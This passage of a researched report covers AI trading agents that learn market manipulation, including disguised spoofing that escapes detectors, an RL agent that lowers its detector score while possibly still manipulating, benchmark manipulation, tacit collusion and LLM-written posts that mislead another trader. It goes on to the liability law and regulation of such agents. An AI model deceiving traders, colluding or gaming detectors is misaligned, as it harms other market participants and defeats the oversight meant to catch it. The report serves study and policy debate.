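| Same trades, no spoofing | 0% | 324 | n/a |
| Undisguised spoofing | 100% | 411 | n/a |
| First disguise | 50% | 362 | 0.59% |
| Second disguise | 30% | 310 | 0% |
| Third disguise | 22% | 303 | 0% |

Disguise weakened the manipulation because the large, one-sided orders that mislead other traders also reveal the spoofer. The later disguises used smaller orders or hid large orders behind smaller ones. Orders were also priced more aggressively, so more of the false ones traded by accident. By the second round, a spoofer earned no more than it would have from the same trades without spoofing.

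The first disguise is more worrying because it escaped the original detector more than 99% of the time and still earned 12% more than trading without spoofing. The next detector caught it every time, but only after training on labelled examples, which a real regulator might not have.

Wang and Wellman cautioned that a better disguise might preserve more of the effect. Their disguising program was not designed to maximise profit, so a spoofer trained for both profit and concealment might do better. They also kept only the 10,944 of 30,000 simulation runs in which the spoofer made its first purchase and then moved the price by at least ten steps. The profit of 411 therefore covers only successful spoofing, which is one reason the gain looks so much larger than the 2% in the earlier model.

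### An agent that discovers spoofing

In these experiments, Wang and Wellman wrote the original spoofing strategy themselves. In his 2016 talk, Wellman had listed it as an open question whether a program could learn manipulation automatically. Byrd (2022) showed in *Learning Not to Spoof* that it could. The program used reinforcement learning, meaning it was trained by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, in this case trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange.

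Byrd's agent could buy immediately, place a bid slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its orders, refresh its bid or do nothing. None of these actions is improper by itself. The simulated market also contained 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book. When Byrd allowed the agent only to buy immediately, sell or wait, it earned an average of $405 a day. With all six actions it earned $61,764, mostly at the expense of the fast traders. It had learned to buy shares, post bids that made demand look strong, and sell after the price rose.

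This shows that an agent can discover spoofing without being told to deceive. But Byrd made the discovery fairly easy by supplying a short list of suitable actions, having already checked that a hand-written spoofing policy could profit from them.

Byrd then used a spoofing detector to guide the training. One method reduced the agent's reward when its recent actions resembled spoofing, and another made such actions less likely. The detector's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.755 to 0.072 or less, and the agent still earned about $20,000 a day. Byrd concluded that it had learned to profit without spoofing.

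The guided agent may still have found a kind of manipulation that the detector missed. The fast traders lost about $85,000 a day on average in the guided agent's market, compared with $1,776 when the agent was unable to spoof. Byrd measured spoofing by the detector's score, and he acknowledged that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour that the detector recognises.

### Losing on trades to move a benchmark

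A spoofer profits in the market it manipulates, whereas a trader manipulating a benchmark may accept losses there to move a reference price that determines the value of its other holdings.

Suppose a fund has a contract that pays it $100,000 for every dollar by which a benchmark exceeds $50. The benchmark is a share's average price over the last hour of trading, weighted by volume. The share is worth $50, and other traders exchange 40,000 shares at that price during the hour. The fund bids $51 and buys 10,000 shares, overpaying by $10,000. The average price becomes (40,000 × $50 + 10,000 × $51) / 50,000 = $50.20, so the contract pays $20,000 and the fund gains $10,000 overall. The people who sold to it also gain $10,000, and the other party to the contract loses $20,000.

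Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, studied this in a continuous market with one manipulator and ten ordinary traders, all starting from zero-intelligence strategies. The benchmark was again the volume-weighted average price. The manipulator's payoff, which included no penalty for manipulation, was its gain from trading plus the benchmark multiplied by its outside holding of either 40 or −40 units. With a holding of 40, raising the benchmark by 100 was worth 4,000.

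The security was worth about 100,000, and the manipulator could shift the price of its orders by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. The ordinary traders could also choose how readily to accept an existing offer. Shearer and her colleagues ran each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and looked for Nash equilibria under three sets of market conditions. In every equilibrium they found, the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500.

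The manipulator lost money on its trades, but its gains from the benchmark more than covered the loss. The ordinary traders gained because the manipulator gave them better prices, so they had no reason to avoid it or help stop it. Yet total gains from trade within the market fell, because the distorted prices sent some units to traders who valued them less. The main losers were outsiders with the opposite stake in the benchmark, whom the model did not simulate. In the real economy these could be borrowers. Loans worth more than $300 trillion depended on LIBOR, the interbank lending rate whose manipulation became a public scandal around 2011.

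Shearer and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one simple type of manipulation and one benchmark formula. They had also told the manipulator which way to shift its prices, so the 2019 experiment could not show that an AI would discover the strategy itself. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The manipulator again lost in the market but gained more from the benchmark, while the other traders benefited.

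### Collusion without an agreement

Manipulation can also involve several agents that never communicate. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by one cent. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by eight cents and each earns 4,000 × $0.04 = $160. If each buys 3,000, the price rises by six cents and each earns $180. But a trader that buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 earns $202.50, so each has an incentive to buy more. Regulators have usually assumed that people need to communicate to keep their purchases low despite this incentive.

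Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes experiments with Winston Dou and Yan Ji in which trading algorithms colluded without communicating. The algorithms used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation. When there was little random trading, they learned that aggressive trading pushed the price past a threshold and led the others to trade aggressively in return, so they held back to avoid this punishment. When there was a lot of random trading, they held back because, after a few unlucky losses, they had abandoned aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, the algorithms did not collude.

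In a second experiment, the researchers gave the algorithms some ability to plan ahead. When a share's value rose, the algorithms bought enough to push its price above that value, then sold to traders following the trend. They coordinated without communicating. Both experiments are a problem for laws that depend on finding an agreement or an intention, since the collusion that came from bad luck involved neither.

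### Simulating secret strategies

Trading firms do not disclose their algorithms, and public market data usually doesn't show which orders came from the same trader. Wang and Wellman could not train a model on real examples of manipulation because too few have been identified. Wellman told Kumar that nobody outside the industry knew how far firms had automated spoofing, but that academics could "reverse engineer what must be going on".

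Researchers can run the same simulated market with and without spoofing and change nothing else, a method also used in the latency arbitrage study. They also know which orders are deceptive because they programmed them. Simulations therefore provide good evidence that a strategy can work, and of who gains and loses when it does.

These models are much weaker evidence of how common or costly a strategy is in real markets. Spoofing in Wang and Wellman's model depends on how many traders use the order book, and collusion in Goldstein's depends on the amount of random trading. Goldstein nevertheless considers his results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets, because awareness of being in a laboratory can affect human volunteers but not an algorithm. That answers one objection to experiments on people, but the algorithm's behaviour also depends on its design and on the other traders, and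 a researcher has to guess at both.

### From trading programs to general agents

Wellman's four traits also describe general-purpose AI agents, which work quickly, run in many copies, act without approval and adapt. The finding most likely to apply to them is that an ordinary objective can lead to a harmful strategy nobody requested. Byrd's guided agent is also a reason to be cautious about any system that learns to score low on a detector, since a low score may mean only that the detector missed something.

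Language models may not behave like these simple learners, however. A Q-learning program learns to spoof only by finding that it is profitable, whereas a language model has probably already been trained on text about spoofing and the laws against it. That could make the model more restrained or quicker to manipulate the market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) puts language models in a market much like Goldstein's, where two traders privately learn an asset's value and never see each other's orders. The prompt tells each model to maximise its total profit and mentions neither collusion nor the law, so any restraint would have to come from the model's training. Models could differ widely here, as they did in Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma tests.

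Boddington and colleagues doubted that lessons from finance could be applied to other fields without examining the assumptions behind them. Finance is already tightly regulated, and Wellman and Rajan took the existing economic system as given. Fear of large losses also gives trading firms a strong incentive to control their agents, an incentive that developers of other agents may lack.

Practical controls are harder to transfer. Byrd could prevent spoofing completely by removing three actions from a list of six, and an exchange can record every order an agent sends it. An agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money has no such short list, and no single institution sees everything it does.

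## Who answers when an AI makes the decision, 2021 to 2026

If a firm tells a trading program only to maximise profit, and the program learns to manipulate a benchmark, there may be nobody to punish under US law. Wellman made this argument with Megan Shearer and two law professors, Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg, in a 2021 draft paper, "The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?".

### Proving intent

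Rauterberg (2025) explains in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that a regulator or private plaintiff has to prove two main things: a manipulative act and scienter, the intent or guilty knowledge that US law usually requires for market manipulation.

The fund described earlier overpaid for shares by $10,000 to collect $20,000 on a contract tied to their average price. If a human trader did this, investigators might find a message telling a colleague to get the average up before the close. If a program learned to do it, the only recorded instruction may be to maximise total profit, which is lawful. The developers may not have planned the trade or known about it. Wellman told Hyperbots that deep reinforcement learning can produce a strategy that nobody programmed and that its developers don't understand.

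The manipulative act is also hard to establish, because the fund really buys and pays for the shares, and its trades look wrong only in light of their purpose. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) describes a sharp split among federal appeals courts over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. In some courts, then, a firm might escape liability even if somebody could prove intent.

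Rauterberg calls the problem "serious and imminent". His evidence is the benchmark simulations, in which two different learning methods, trained separately, both learned to manipulate. The behavior is therefore not limited to one algorithm, but the simulations don't show how soon or how often real trading programs will do the same.

### Rules that don't depend on intent

The 2021 draft proposed defining manipulation by conduct. A regulator could ask, for example, whether a trader kept buying at a loss while holding a contract that gained from the higher price. That test would catch the program, but it could also catch an honest fund that held such a contract and urgently needed the shares. Intent currently separates the two. Rauterberg would rely less on criminal punishment and more on supervision with lighter penalties, so that a mistaken finding does less damage.

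Barr and his co-authors also wanted more oversight before harm occurs, including licensing and impact assessments. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, would act as gatekeepers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, already requires developers of trading algorithms to register as securities traders, and EU rules already require firms to test algorithms for unintended behaviour.

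Gatekeepers can only stop conduct they can see. The fund's broker sees it buy 10,000 shares, but if the fund's contract is with a bank elsewhere, the broker can't know that the fund profits from a higher price. Someone would have to collect information on both the shares and the contract.

### The AI loophole

In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 20 September 2023, Wellman presented the uncertainty about intent as one example of an "AI loophole", a gap in laws that assume a person makes the decision. He did not object to trading programs in general. His group had found that automated market makers can help investors in thinly traded markets, particularly when they compete with one another, but can take gains from investors in busy markets.

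The size of the loophole depends on what a law requires. In the Senate Banking Committee transcript *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that a lender cannot discriminate and then claim "AI made me do it". Melissa Koide, head of the research organisation FinRegLab, agreed that the lender stays responsible for outcomes that violate the law. Manipulation law leaves a larger loophole because much of it depends on somebody's state of mind.

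Senator Chris Van Hollen asked whether a person who had merely told a program to maximise profit would be liable for manipulation. Wellman said his law school colleagues considered the answer "at best unclear". He added that even developers who wanted to prevent manipulation would find it very hard to make sure they had done so.

Daniel Gorfine, a former chief innovation officer at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, thought existing law might apply more widely. Financial firms already have to manage the risks of the models they use, and he said proper practice would include controls against this kind of manipulation. A firm that wilfully avoided building them "sounds reckless to me", he said, and recklessness "seems to come very close" to intent. He added that he had not looked into the legal question specifically.

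Gorfine's argument gets stronger as the danger becomes better known. A firm that trains an agent on profit alone can no longer easily claim the result was unforeseeable, because researchers have published it. But recklessness doesn't cover a firm that failed to think about the problem.

Senator Mark Warner asked the witnesses whether AI's threat to markets called for a new law, higher penalties or a lower burden of proof. In December 2023 he introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, which Rauterberg says his group's research partly inspired. The bill would have removed the scienter requirement for people who deploy an AI that violates securities law, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Congress did not pass it before the session ended in January 2025.

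The possible standards lead to different results when a program manipulates a market and nobody at the firm wanted it to:

| Standard | Firm ignored a known risk | Firm carelessly overlooked the risk | Firm took reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| FAIRR Act | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |

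Rauterberg describes the FAIRR Act as essentially a negligence standard, so liability would depend largely on what counted as reasonable. A firm could test its program thoroughly, miss the harmful strategy and owe nothing, leaving the other parties to the contract to bear the loss. Strict liability would make the firm pay but give firms less reason to document their precautions, since precautions would be no defence.

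In April 2026, four lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) still listed proving intent among the main challenges for regulators when an algorithm develops a manipulative strategy by itself.

### Whether to wait for harm

Gorfine and Wellman disagreed more openly about timing. Senator Mike Rounds asked how Congress could regulate AI without making a mess of it. Gorfine answered that finance already had the right "scaffolding", and that regulators should identify specific risks and then write rules for them. He said broad rules written too early would most hurt small firms and community banks, which can't afford to invest in a tool that a regulator may later block.

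Wellman replied that responding before a risk materialises is "sometimes essential to avoiding really terrible outcomes", because people can understand which areas are dangerous well before anything goes wrong in them.

Gorfine then said that he and Wellman were closer than they sounded, and that regulators had been right to put more controls on high-frequency trading once its risks were known. He later called learned manipulation "an important risk that the professor is identifying", so he seems to have accepted that a simulation can identify a risk. They still disagreed about the remedy. Gorfine wanted firms to build better controls and regulators to improve their surveillance under existing law, while Wellman doubted that existing law covered the case.

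Koide pointed out that existing expectations for managing model risk do not apply equally across the financial system, and that some people in the industry favoured extending basic requirements to lenders and other providers that aren't banks.

### Manipulation through language

Wellman's testimony raised a newer danger from language models. Trading was easy to automate partly because a program only had to read and send orders. With language models, programs can also question people to obtain otherwise unavailable information, or spread false information. He expected manipulators to use AI in pump-and-dump schemes, in which someone talks up a share they own and then sells it. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, published by Risk.net, he called "supercharged manipulation" likely, since manipulation is already common and manipulators will use the latest tools.

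False content can move prices. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, a fake AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon set off $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes.

In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) tested whether a program could learn to do this without being told to. He replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies' shares and one fund, and added two traders. One read simulated social media posts about once a minute, judged whether they were mostly positive or negative, and traded accordingly. The other was a reinforcement learning agent. At each step, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and set the mood, on a scale from −1 to 1, of a post that a small language model then wrote about the share.

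The agent's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio. When its posts reached the other trader, its average profit rose 50%, from about $533 to $803 per session, and it did better in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to steer the other trader to its own advantage.

The size of the effect is doubtful. The misled trader's average loss rose by only $2.45, from $17.30 to $19.75, so nearly all of the agent's extra $270 came from somewhere else. It may have come from the replayed orders, which could not adapt to the manipulation. Chance may also explain part of it, because results for most of the securities varied by well over $1,000 from run to run. Byrd also tested the posts only on the periods the agent had trained on, against a reader that never learned to discount them.

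The system's design matters more to the law than its profit. Nothing in the trading agent's inputs showed that its second number controlled the tone of a post. The language model received recent orders and a mood, but not the agent's holdings. Neither component had what a human needs to intend a pump-and-dump, yet together they could carry one out. An investigator would have to look for intent in the person who connected them, who may only have wanted a profitable program.

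Wellman's third concern was that if the best models need the largest collections of data, the few organisations that own them could gain extraordinary advantages in trading. He raised this as a question for research and gave no evidence that it had happened. He also told the committee that AI could have the opposite effect if access were equitable, by giving ordinary people powerful tools and broad knowledge.

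### Audits, disclosure and fairness

Senator Tina Smith asked Wellman how landlords and tenants could trust automated screening of rental applications. Wellman said there was no general way to guarantee that such a model is right, and that its mistakes are dangerous because a company can repeat them systematically on a large scale. He favoured having outsiders either certify a model before use or audit it afterwards, with government setting the criteria and evaluating models continually.

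In the Hyperbots interview, Wellman said he hoped companies would start selling tools for this, and that regulation could help create the market for them. He also acknowledged that any audit is limited because the auditor certifies a result on the assumption that the client's information is true.

When John Kennedy asked about disclosure, Wellman agreed that consumers should know when they are talking to a robot and who owns it, so that they know whose interests it represents. In the interview, he made a similar proposal for markets, saying it should be possible to trace on whose behalf an algorithm acts. If the owner is unknown, people harmed by the algorithm have nobody to bring a claim against.

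Kennedy then described a lending model that all experts agreed best predicted who would repay. He asked whether government should be able to reject it because it approved too few people from some group. Wellman said that could be legitimate if the decisions had systematic negative effects on society, and that the most accurate model was not necessarily the best. Kennedy said this sounded like quotas, which Wellman denied.

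Wellman named fairness as the other consideration but gave no rule for how much accuracy to give up for it. The choice may be easier than Kennedy's example suggests. FinRegLab had found that automated methods could produce a range of alternative lending models with smaller gaps between demographic groups than traditional methods did. If two models predict repayment almost equally well, a lender can choose the one with the smaller gap and lose little accuracy. Gorfine noted that lenders already had to look for less discriminatory alternatives. He disagreed with Wellman on Kennedy's question, saying that government should not intervene against a system that was both fairer and more accurate than existing credit scores. His answer doesn't cover the harder case, in which a model is more accurate but less fair.

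### When people stop supervising

Wellman's interview with Hyperbots, apparently from October 2024, gives reasons to doubt that people will keep watching what AI does, though many proposals for accountability assume they will. He said he saw "no ultimate limits to AI" and expected machines eventually to do almost everything better than people. He pointed to chess, where for about 15 years after computers overtook the best human players, a person and a computer together could beat either alone, but after that the person added little.

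He described the same drift in trading, where firms watched their programs closely at first and less closely as they came to trust them. A passage in the transcript describes keeping humans in the loop as "a kind of crutch", because people become overwhelmed, then too expensive, and are then removed. Hyperbots attributes this passage to the interviewer, but it reads like part of Wellman's answer, and the page's summary lists the view among the conversation's main points.

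Wellman expected people to build AI tools to monitor other AIs. He admitted that this only adds another AI to supervise, makes human control more indirect and can itself create large risks. He had no complete solution, and called for heavy investment in safety systems. He also said researchers did not understand well enough how interacting AIs could set off a crash. Barr, by then a senior official at the Federal Reserve, shared this worry, and warned in a February 2025 speech that the speed and ubiquity of AI "could generate new risks at wide scale" (quoted in Fishman, 2025).

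Still, Wellman thought finance might lead other industries in regulating AI, because its companies already have large compliance departments and expect to follow rules. That advantage is smaller when the AI comes from a company outside finance.

### Agents in ordinary people's accounts

Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that the brokerage Public introduced AI agents for its customers on 31 March 2026, and that Robinhood began letting customers' agents trade shares on 27 May. A customer can now connect another company's agent to a brokerage account and let it trade.

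US regulators have mostly applied existing rules. Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. Taken literally, this would close much of the loophole Wellman describes. But Atkins was giving his own views, and a speech cannot remove the intent requirement from manipulation law.

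Brokers also have duties to supervise. The law firm Debevoise warned in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) that brokers and advisers who use agents without meaningful human oversight run a significant risk of breaking existing SEC and FINRA rules. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* discusses agents that devise and execute trades, and encourages firms to set up strong supervision. These duties resemble the gatekeeping that Barr and his co-authors proposed, and they work best when the broker itself chose the agent.

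They are harder to apply when the customer brings the agent. Seven House Democrats raised this with the SEC on 23 June 2026 in a letter led by Foster and Sherman (2026). They noted that brokers say in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise or audit the agents, while AI developers have operated largely outside securities regulation. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and spends a customer's savings on one volatile share. The broker can point to its disclosure, the developer can say it is not a broker or an adviser, and the customer approved the connection but not the trade.

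In the letter, the members asked the SEC 13 questions, including whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's duties, when an agent's developer must register, and what liability developers bear. They also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way, and whether false information or hidden instructions could hijack them. Their last question was whether Congress needed to give the SEC more authority. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology. Rounds had criticised that proposal as overregulation at the Senate hearing, and the SEC has since withdrawn it. The members asked for answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August.

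Warner (2026) also continued to press for clarity, arguing in a letter to the Treasury secretary on 2 June that unclear rules for AI agents hold back innovation and put financial institutions and their customers at risk.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, addresses liability more directly. According to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the draft would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Traders who lost money to an agent's manipulation might then have a claim against its developer without proving that anyone intended the harm. A customer whose own agent wasted their savings might not have such a claim, because an agent's user may not count as a third party.
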